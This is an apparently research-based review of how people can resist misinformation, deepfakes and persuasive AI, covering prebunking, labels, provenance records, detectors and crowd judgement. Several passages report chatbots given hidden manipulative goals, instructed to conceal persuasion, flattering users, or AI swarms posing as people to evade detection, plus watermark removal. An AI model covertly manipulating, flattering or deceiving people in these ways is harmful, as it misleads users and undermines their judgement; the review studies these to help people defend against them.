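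The two sides may disagree less about judgement than it seems. Every gain in the table is above zero, and a large pooled analysis can detect a small benefit that single experiments miss. They disagree more about suspicion, since most shifts in the right-hand column are larger than the gains. Simchon and colleagues included many experiments on other games and on videos, which could explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that prebunking in general probably improves judgement slightly, while Bad News by itself has often made people more suspicious.

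Prebunking can also reach people outside experiments. For *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) ran a campaign on Instagram and then tested 806 users with the platform's quiz feature. Those who had seen the campaign were 21 percentage points better at identifying the manipulation in a news headline, and the effect lasted five months. This is impressive for a social media campaign, but people who recognise a technique may still not know whether a claim is true. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) cite five studies with 7,286 people in which lessons on emotional manipulation helped people recognise it. The lessons made them better at telling true from false only when combined with a reminder to think about accuracy.

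### How quickly prebunking fades

The most thorough study of how the effects of prebunking fade is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025), which reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about human-caused global warming. Without prebunking, their average estimate of scientific agreement fell from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read a message warning them about such claims, it rose from 85% to 92%.

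The benefit of that message was 0.74 standard deviations on the same day, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. People who read it again on day eight had a benefit of 0.48 on day 29, although the difference from a single reading could be due to chance. Videos also remained effective for a month. The effect of the game Bad News started at 0.78 but was no longer clear after nine days, and playing again didn't clearly restore it. Maertens and colleagues measured the game's effect only on misleading posts, so part of the effect that faded may have been suspicion of posts in general.

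How long the protection lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered, and less on how motivated they were to resist. Repeating a lesson is therefore likely to help more than making it more alarming.

AI can write prebunking material cheaply. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested such material on 5,432 American voters just before the 2024 presidential election, in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*. Some voters received AI-written rebuttals of rumours about voter fraud or dead people on the electoral roll, either as an article or through a chatbot, while others received neutral material. Everyone then read real published articles that made the false claims. The rebuttals lowered confidence in the rumours immediately, and the effect remained about a week after the election.

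The articles worked about as well as the chatbots, though only a tenth of participants were assigned articles, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. The rebuttals also lowered confidence in rumours they didn't mention. Trust in elections rose at the same time, which suggests that this drop in confidence wasn't simply due to people becoming more suspicious in general.

### Reminders to think about accuracy

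The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people often share false stories because they aren't thinking about whether the stories are true, not because they couldn't tell. Someone scrolling through a feed may be thinking about what will amuse or please their friends. An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether a headline is accurate and leaves them to use what they already know. *Countering Misinformation*, a review of the field, classes such prompts as nudges, which guide behaviour by changing the setting in which people make choices, and prebunking as a boost, which aims to improve people's abilities.

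Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled 20 of their group's experiments with 26,863 Americans. Prompting people to think about accuracy reduced their stated willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. The effect on actual behaviour was smaller in a field test on Twitter, where advertisements showed users three prompts a day for more than a week. Among active users who had shared misinformation before, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7% to 6.3%.

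Effects of this size could be worthwhile for a platform with millions of users, since a prompt costs very little. But people learn nothing from a prompt, so there is little reason to expect its effect to last once they stop seeing it. It also can't help someone who thinks carefully about a false claim and still believes it.

### Checking sources and media literacy

Professional fact-checkers often use a method called lateral reading. They leave an unfamiliar website and look up what others say about it, instead of examining the site itself for signs of quality. This works because a website's owner controls how it looks but not what others write about it.

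Students can learn lateral reading. *Lateral reading on the open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 499 high-school students in an American school district. Teachers gave some classes six 50-minute lessons on the method, and students in these classes improved more at judging online sources than similar students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes but did not assign students at random, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gain.

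Searching can also mislead people. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked people to judge news articles and encouraged some of them to search online first. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, especially when the search results included low-quality sources. When a false story is new, most of the pages about it may repeat it. People who did their own searching in the experiment by Churina and colleagues may have done so well partly because fact-checkers had already judged nearly all the claims.

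Media literacy lessons usually combine advice on sources with tips for spotting suspicious headlines. In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment...* (2020), Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested a short list of such tips. The tips improved how well people told mainstream from false news by 26.5% in the United States and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians surveyed online. They had no detectable effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where few people used social media. Several weeks later, some of the benefit remained in the United States but not in India.

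These lessons can have the same side effect as Bad News. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested media literacy tips, fact-checks and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three lowered belief in false information, but also made accurate information seem less credible. A lesson can still improve judgement if it lowers belief in false claims more than in true ones. But since most news is true, even a small loss of belief in it could outweigh the benefit.

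### Comparing the methods directly

Researchers usually test each method with their own headlines and questions, which makes the results hard to compare. *Combating misinformation*, a study of 33,233 Americans, avoided this problem by testing nine methods, including accuracy prompts, literacy tips, prebunking and debunking, in the same setting. Participants saw true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the methods helped people distinguish the true headlines from the others, both when judging accuracy and when deciding what to share. Since these methods work in different ways, probably no single weakness explains why people believe or share false news.

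The newest comparison, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, October 2026), tested a lesson designed to avoid making people too suspicious. An AI model identified the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of them. The full lesson taught people to recognise 13 groups of strategies and, because true claims also use such appeals, reminded them that using a strategy does not make a claim false.

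The researchers randomly assigned 749 Americans to the full lesson, the strategies alone, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Participants then rated how believable they found 7 true claims and 13 AI-written false ones. Compared with no lesson, the full lesson widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance. The probability of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, which only just met the usual standard for statistical significance.

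The lesson helped more when people knew little about the topic, widening the gap by 0.42 points for unfamiliar claims and 0.04 for familiar ones. Belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, so the lesson avoided the side effect that Hoes and colleagues found. The accuracy prompt had no clear effect, but this isn't strong evidence against Pennycook and Rand's account. All participants were already thinking about whether the claims were believable, so the prompt had little inattention to correct.

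### Warning people about a persuasive chatbot

Lessons about manipulative techniques may not help much against a persuasive AI. They often teach people to notice emotional language and conspiracy theories, but the most persuasive chatbots tested by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues relied on many factual claims. In several recent experiments, researchers have therefore warned people about the chatbot itself.

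Telling people only that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They instructed it to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support for the policy |
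|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label told people little they didn't already know, since at least 98% of every group realised they were talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that labels did not make written messages less persuasive, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Yet since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. That rule does not require companies to reveal what the chatbot is meant to achieve.

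Revealing the chatbot's aim halved its effect, but a fraudster or a covert campaign won't reveal its aim. A general warning doesn't depend on the sender's honesty. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. The participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to change their political views. Also telling them which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference.

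Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, but the warnings took only about 2 points off an average shift of about 8, which is closer to a quarter. The two results probably differ because they were averaged across topics in different ways, and the 8-point figure is very uncertain. The warnings clearly helped, but whether they halve persuasion is less certain than the 48% estimate suggests.

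### Do warnings also block the truth?

The warnings did not noticeably lower trust in AI generally, which is encouraging, but this doesn't show that people became better at telling honest persuasion from manipulation. The experiments covered political opinions, where both sides often have reasonable arguments, and did not compare an honest chatbot with a dishonest one.

A warning can make an honest chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT was instructed to argue truthfully for the view that most academic economists hold. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points among people who had first read that ChatGPT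 was biased against their party. The share who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it.

These people wrote more and argued harder with the chatbot, which would be a good response to a misleading chatbot but here helped them keep a mistaken belief. Politicians who accuse AI of bias could therefore make corrections less effective, including conversations like those in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories. The best warnings would be specific and true, so that they reduce the influence of misleading chatbots but not honest ones.

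### Warnings during the conversation

Software can also watch a conversation and point out manipulation as it happens. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, an interface named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and explained what it might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than without the interface, the largest reduction in any of these experiments. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the study doesn't show how people would react if the software wrongly flagged an honest one.

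Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared warnings during a conversation with prebunking beforehand. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI that sometimes flattered them or pushed particular brands. Without help, people followed 71.7% of the AI's manipulative recommendations. Brief warnings at the relevant moments reduced this to 53.7%, while prebunking made no clear difference. Asking people to write a response to each warning didn't seem to help further. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from prebunking.

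People could also report manipulative replies themselves, but 80% never did. The warnings changed people's behaviour but did not make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. If that is generally true, warning software protects people only while it is running.

Noticing a problem may not be enough to resist it either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they remained about as sure that they had been right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Flattery may be harder to discount than a political argument because people want it to be true. The banner also said only that the chatbot "may"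 flatter them, so each person could assume that this time the praise was deserved.

### Learning how the persuader works

There is much less evidence on whether people can learn to resist AI without a warning beside the conversation. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Train Yourself as an LLM*. They built a game in which people act as a language model in training. Players predict words, imitate example answers and choose the replies that people would prefer, while learning how a model can learn to persuade. The 274 participants either played the game or watched a video about the history of AI. They then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

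Playing the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, which would turn a 50% chance into about 37%. The result was only just statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to a reduction of about two-thirds. Participants talked to the chatbot in the same session as the game, so the experiment didn't test whether the benefit lasts. Success rates were also lower for the charity appeal, which wasn't a manipulation people needed to resist.

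Learning about AI doesn't always make people more careful. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Puppart and Aru in which a short AI literacy lesson failed to stop people relying too much on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. They suggest that a little knowledge can give people a false sense of understanding the system. To find out whether practice builds resistance, researchers would need to have people practise with misleading chatbots, then test them weeks later, without warnings, on honest and dishonest ones.

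## Can labels, source records, detectors and crowds help?

When a fake has no visible or audible flaws, people have to learn that it is fake from something else, such as a label on the post, a record attached to the file, a detector or other people. Using any of these still takes some skill.

### What a label tells people

An "AI-generated" label only describes how an item was made, but readers tend to treat it as a sign of whether the message is true as well. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In their first experiment, the label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false and whether a journalist or ChatGPT had written it. Labelling false headlines as "false" lowered their ratings by 9.33 points. A second experiment suggested that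 the AI label caused doubt because readers assumed AI had written the whole article. The label had no clear effect when they learned that AI had only polished a journalist's text.

Labels have similar effects on pictures. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI images that had circulated on social media. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. The AI label barely changed people's willingness to share or like the post. Labelling an image as misleading therefore seems more useful, but somebody has to check the claim first.

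All of those images were misleading, so the experiments could not show what labels do to honest posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people from the United States and the EU both true and false claims, each with either an AI image or an ordinary photograph. Labels slightly helped people reject false claims with AI images (84.9% correct with a label and 82.1% without). They also led people to believe fewer of the true claims with AI images and more of the false claims with ordinary photographs. Sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell true claims from false ones, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. The drop was barely statistically significant, but there was no sign that labels improved judgement overall.

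### Do unlabelled fakes gain credibility?

No platform will label every fake, so people might take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* with 877 German Instagram users. Each saw six real and six AI-generated images, and for two-thirds of the users, three of the AI images were labelled. On a 100-point scale, the label lowered people's belief that the pictured event had happened by about 9 points, while belief in the unlabelled images rose by about 2 points.

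*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which reports two experiments with 11,044 people, found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines.

The German result is less worrying than it sounds, because belief clearly rose only for real photographs, which deserved more belief. Belief in unlabelled fakes rose by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. Even if it rose by the full 2 points, labelling would reduce average belief in fakes once a platform labelled more than about 17% of them, assuming the rise stayed the same however many were labelled. But the most harmful fakes may be the least likely to carry a label, since their makers have the most reason to avoid one.

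### Fakes that persuade people who know they are fake

Even a correct and specific warning doesn't cancel a deepfake's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), using a deepfake of an invented official admitting that he had taken a bribe. In their second experiment, 86.5% of people who saw the video without a warning thought he was guilty because of it, compared with 47.1% of those who first read that it was a deepfake. The figure was 10.4% in a comparison group that watched a version with noise over the incriminating words.

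Some of the warned viewers may not have believed the warning, but in the first experiment, 54% of the 52 people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on what the man said in it. In a third experiment, where a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, the figure was 50%.

The official and the influencer were both fictional, so some participants may have judged them as they would a film character, who can be guilty even though an actor plays him. Participants also had almost no other information. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) supplied more background in an experiment with 1,250 British adults. A deepfake video showed a witness accusing a local politician of a hit-and-run, and a warning again removed only part of the video's effect.

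The scoring probably exaggerates how much influence remained after the warning. Participants counted as partly influenced if they wrote that people had accused the politician but nobody could confirm the accusation, whereas the comparison group had never heard it. The warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", so some suspicion could be reasonable.

Wrong warnings also do harm. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the genuine recording was a deepfake, the share who judged the official guilty based on the recording fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A mistaken label could therefore give a guilty politician the liar's dividend without the politician having to claim that the recording is fake.

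### How a provenance record works

A provenance record can support a genuine file as well as expose a generated one. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and it works roughly as follows:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes a statement about the file, such as which tool made it and when.
2. The tool calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then signs the statement and the hash with a secret key. A certificate attached to the record identifies the key's owner.
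3. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed statement that refers to the earlier one.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and checks that it recognises whoever issued the certificate.

If someone edits the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A successful check shows that the key's owner vouched for the file and its history. The caption could still be false or the scene staged, and a camera could sign a genuine photograph of a fake on a screen.

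A missing record shows very little. Older photographs never had one. Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out that taking a screenshot removes the record, and that uploading the file to a platform that doesn't support the standard can remove it too. Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the standard, but most large platforms still rely mainly on users to declare AI content. Adoption also doesn't show how many records survive an upload or how many users see them.

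Watermarks are part of the picture or sound itself, so removing the attached data doesn't remove them. Some are visible, like the logo that moves around videos from OpenAI's Sora, and others are invisible, like Google's SynthID, which Google designed to survive cropping. A checker for one company's watermark can't identify fakes from another company's generator. Attackers can also remove or forge watermarks. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) cites research in which such attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time when the attacker knew how the system worked. A forged watermark could make genuine footage look generated.

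### What the law requires

The EU's transparency rules, in Article 50 of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, explains that companies providing generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Those who use the generators must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

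The EU changed the timetable shortly before the rules began, in an amending law published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Generators already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer ones had to do so from 2 August (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, nobody has to label content published before the rules applied.

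China's rules go further. Pawelczyk and colleagues report that since September 2025 China has required visible labels and hidden data on all AI-generated content, with penalties for removing labels and for marking human work as AI-generated. The United States has no comparable national rule. President Biden's 2023 order promoted watermarking standards, but the Trump administration repealed it in 2025.

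These laws mostly affect people who intend to obey them. The man who called Del Mastro was already committing fraud, so a duty to label the cloned voice would not have stopped him. Marking more legitimate AI content could even help fraudsters a little, if the public comes to assume that anything unmarked is real.

### Combining people and detectors

Detectors work without a forger's cooperation, but they make many mistakes, including on videos from the newest generators in DF26. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, asked whether people and detectors could correct each other's errors. They tested 200 people and 95 academic detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, one from YouTube and one that volunteers filmed at home on their phones. Half of each set was fake. About six people judged each video, and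 the researchers combined their ratings, giving more weight to more accurate judges.

| Who judged | Correct on YouTube videos | Correct on phone videos |
|---|---|---|
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector, on average | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement came from combining several people's judgments. Adding detectors raised accuracy by another 5 points on the YouTube videos but did not improve it on the phone videos.

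People and detectors tended to make different mistakes. In 22 of the 27 cases where the combined human judgement was confidently wrong, people had taken a fake for real. The detectors' combined judgement was confidently wrong eight times, always by calling a real video fake. Postiglione and colleagues stress that no video badly misled both groups, but errors this rare would almost never fall on the same video by chance anyway. The system that combined people and detectors made no confident errors, partly because averaging two judgements pulls the result towards the middle. An uncertain result is still useful if it leads somebody to investigate.

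Combining judgements works only if each viewer notices something. If six viewers made independent errors, their joint d′ would be about 2.4 times that of one viewer. That would raise d′ from 0.77 to about 1.9 for DF26 as a whole, but only from 0.04 to 0.1 for the hardest LTX clips, which is still close to guessing. The real gain would be smaller, because the same clips tend to fool many people. On the YouTube videos, combining judgements raised people's score in this study from 74.3% to 89.0%, compared with the roughly 94% expected if their errors had been independent.

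A newsroom or a court could have six people and a set of detectors examine an important video, but someone on the phone to a supposed kidnapper couldn't assemble such a team. The six people would need to record their own judgements before seeing the detectors' results, or they might copy those results. Constant help from detectors could also leave them with less practice at judging videos themselves.

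### Asking a chatbot

Most people are more likely to ask a chatbot. In *AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, tested how well this works. Its analysts made 20 Sora videos of false news stories, removed the Sora logo with a free tool, and asked three chatbots about each video, once with "is this real" and once with "is this AI-generated".

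With the logo removed, Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the logo in place, the failure rates fell to 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. Grok described one video with the logo as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist. The chatbots' answers seldom included a warning that they had no way of checking. ChatGPT gave one in 2.5% of tests, although OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated.

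NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures and included no real videos, so its test shows that these chatbots missed fakes in January 2026, but not how well they could tell fakes from real footage. Gemini identified all five images from Google's generator after NewsGuard removed their visible marks, probably because it can read SynthID. Users would need to know which generators a chatbot can recognise, and that "no sign of AI" may only mean that the fake came from a generator the chatbot can't recognise.

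Even an accurate checker may not help if people misread its uncertainty. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an AI model identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

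### Asking a crowd

On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, people judge suspicious pictures and videos together. Elmas studied 285 posts in which the poster already knew the answer and was testing the others, while a bot kept the answer hidden for 12 hours. The crowd judged 72.3% of the posts correctly. It caught 95 of 119 AI items but also called 55 of 166 real ones AI. That gives a d′ of about 1.27 and a c of about −0.2, which means the crowd leaned towards answering "fake".

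The crowd also became more suspicious over the year. The odds that it would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. It seems to have caught more AI items too, and its overall accuracy showed no clear change. These results are consistent with the crowd becoming more suspicious but no more skilled, though its members and the posts also changed. The answers also depend on what the person who posted each item said about it.

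About 70% of the comments that gave reasons pointed to something visible or audible, such as odd hands or lighting. Only 3.9% reported tracing the item to its source, which can settle the question when inspecting the item can't. Source checks appeared in 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions, and Elmas concludes that the crowd picks out the best evidence. Some of that increase would happen anyway, because a summary covers many comments. If each comment had a 3.9% chance of including a source check, about 21% of six-comment discussions would contain at least one. Asking a crowd still has an advantage, because one person who finds the original can inform everybody else.

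Community Notes, on the social platform X, uses a similar process but reaches people who haven't asked for help. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note once enough people who usually disagree with one another have rated it helpful. Elmas cites research that found both promise and limitations in this system. Agreement takes time, so the first people to see a false post see it without a note, and on divisive subjects users may never agree.

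### Trusting whoever runs the system

All these aids require people to trust someone else. *In Post-Authenticity AI Age, Knowledge Institutions Matter More than Ever* (Wihbey, 2025) argues that a certificate of authenticity is useless to people who distrust its issuer or no longer care whether content is real. In focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held before their experiment, people worried about wrong labels and about how much power labelling would give platforms, although most still wanted labels.

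The experiments suggest that people can also trust labels too much. Höltervennhoff and colleagues mislabelled some images for one group, and that group still used labels to judge whether claims were true. Clark and Lewandowsky found some evidence that people distrust labels. In their first experiment, only 42% of the people who thought the labelled video was fake mentioned the warning as a reason, while 62% mentioned something in the video. But asking people why a video seems fake may prompt them to describe the video.

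Technology can reduce how much people have to take on trust, though Wihbey is right that it can't remove the need for trust. To rely on a newspaper's digitally signed photograph, a reader has to believe that the newspaper kept its signing key safe and that the certificate's issuer checked who owned the key. The reader doesn't have to share the newspaper's politics, and a rival newspaper can run the same check. A signature won't persuade someone who thinks the newspaper stages its pictures, since it only confirms who took them.

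People can often check private matters without relying on an institution, as Del Mastro did when she called her daughter. Nobody can check claims about a distant war or a politician's private remarks that way, so people who trust no source at all will get little help from any of these aids.

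## How much damage is being done to public knowledge?

People who trust no source are a problem for others as well as for themselves, because a society has to agree on some facts before it can act on them. Researchers disagree sharply about how much AI is damaging people's ability to agree on facts.

### The case for alarm

*Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines epistemic security as how reliably a society can avert threats to the processes that produce, distribute and assess reliable information. In a pandemic, for example, millions of people have to accept roughly the same facts in time to act on them. The report came out two years before ChatGPT, and the trends it describes are older than generated media. Competition for attention rewards whatever catches the eye, insular communities reject unwelcome information,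 and new technology makes it harder to judge a source.

AI adds to these worries, and the argument for alarm now runs roughly as follows:

1. AI makes convincing false content almost free to produce.
2. AI can tailor that content to each person, which makes it more persuasive.
3. Good fakes weaken recordings as evidence, so falsehoods become harder to disprove.
4. A society that believes more falsehoods, or can't settle disputes with evidence, will be slower to agree on facts and act on them.

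*Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (Seger, 2023; GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, so public knowledge could stay as good as it is now and still become inadequate. For example, if a disease stops spreading once 70% of people are vaccinated, a society can stop it even if many people are misinformed and refuse the vaccine, but if the threshold is 95%, very few can refuse. The argument is hard to test without agreed measures of how much epistemic security a society has and how much it needs. Later workshops, described in Tech Policy Press' *Why crisis resilience depends on epistemic security*, explored the problem through invented crises, which can show how a society might fail but not how likely it is to fail.

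The newest concern is groups of AI agents that pose as people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of agents that keep their own identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, and adjust to how people respond, with little human supervision. Older bots often posted near-identical messages, so platforms could find them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. Agents with their own slang and posting habits would be harder to catch.

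Such a group could fake agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each independent report of an event multiplies the odds that it happened by 1.5. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by about 58, taking a reader from 20% to 94% sure. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they count as one report at most, so a reader who can't see the connection will be 94% sure when they should be at most 27% sure.

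Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components needed for fully autonomous swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that such swarms are widely used.

### The sceptical case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand and attention limit misinformation more than supply does. False content has no effect until somebody sees it, and the internet already holds far more of it than people read. A small, very active group consumes most of it, and they tend to seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Producing more would therefore reach few new readers. Improving its quality would also add little, since most people seldom see misinformation and forgers could already use tools such as Photoshop.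 Personalising it doesn't remove the main obstacle either, which is the cost of reaching people.

They add that AI can improve reliable news too. Because reliable news is much more common, they calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. That figure depends on what counts as balance. If someone reads 98 reliable stories and 2 false ones, and AI adds two of each, the additions are equal, but reliable news has grown by about 2% and false news has doubled.

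Mercier also argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. Simon and Altay (2025) collect evidence for this in *Don't Panic (Yet)*. An analysis of 40 field experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. An eight-month experiment showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each, with minimal effects. A review of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries found that people are good at telling true news from false, and that they are more likely to reject true news than to believe false news.

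That last finding also partly supports the case for alarm, because if people are already too sceptical, fakes could do more harm by adding to their doubts than by making them believe lies.

In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, Habgood-Coote (2023) challenges the claim that fakes will destroy the value of recordings. People have always manipulated photographs, yet photographs have remained useful evidence. Drawing on the philosopher Dominic Lopes, he attributes this to social norms. Where photographs serve as evidence, people consider manipulating them unprofessional and punish it. On his account, viewers have always relied on a well-run social practice, whereas Rini thinks video has let them rely on something close to their own eyes. Deceptive deepfakes make the practice less reliable but don't change the kind of knowledge it provides.

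One objection is that norms mainly restrain people with a reputation to lose. They restrain a newspaper photographer much more than someone posting anonymously or a telephone fraudster, and AI has made forgery easier for all of them. Habgood-Coote wants more attention paid to how societies enforce these norms and less to detection technology, but he doesn't claim that deepfakes are harmless.

### Which premises have held up?

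Experiments have given little support to the claim that tailoring makes false content much more persuasive. In the largest ones, using stored personal data added less than half a percentage point to political persuasion. The effects of conversations with AI also faded over the following months, so a single conversation is less likely to do lasting damage.

Some sceptical premises also look weaker now. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier called the idea of chatbots befriending people and then misinforming them "entirely speculative". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that tens of millions of people now use AI companion services and that ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier. In experiments, conversations with AI have moved opinions by around 10 points, whereas campaign adverts may barely move voters. AI has also beaten expert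 human persuaders. Simon and Altay also suggested that language models might persuade better when the evidence is on their side, but Costello and colleagues later found no such advantage on average among people unsure about a conspiracy theory.

Low demand for misinformation protects people less when they aren't choosing what to read. Someone who asks a chatbot a question isn't looking for misinformation but may still get some. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They infer that the articles are really aimed at the software that collects training data for language models.

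Trusted outlets can also publish false stories. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who says legitimate outlets were publishing this material. This weakens the argument that people are safe because they stick to sources they know, although it doesn't show that the stories changed any reader's mind.

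### From a laboratory effect to a social one

An experiment measures how much a message persuades people who have agreed to pay attention to it. The effect on society also depends on how many people the message reaches, how many of them pay attention, what else they hear, how often they hear the message again and how quickly the effect fades.

The table compares two ways of using a persuasive AI in a country with 10 million voters. In one, a campaign advertises its own chatbot. In the other, somebody biases an assistant that many voters already use. All the numbers are invented, though the 10-point shift and the fading in the first column resemble results from the British persuasion experiments.

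| | Advertised chatbot | Familiar assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Voters it reaches | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Voters who discuss the issue with it | 40,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Shift straight after a conversation | 10 points | 10 points |
| Shift once they hear the other side | 5 points | 5 points |
| Shift remaining on polling day | 2 points | 4 points |
| Average shift across all voters | 0.008 points | 0.6 points |

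The advertised chatbot has almost no effect on the country because only 2% of the people who see the advert talk to it. The assistant has 75 times the effect, although it is no more persuasive in a single conversation. Most of the difference is because a larger share of the people it reaches talk to it. The rest comes from its larger reach and from repeated conversations, which make the effect fade less. Even a shift of 0.6 points on an attitude scale does not mean a shift of 0.6% of the vote, since most people who move a few points will still vote the same way.

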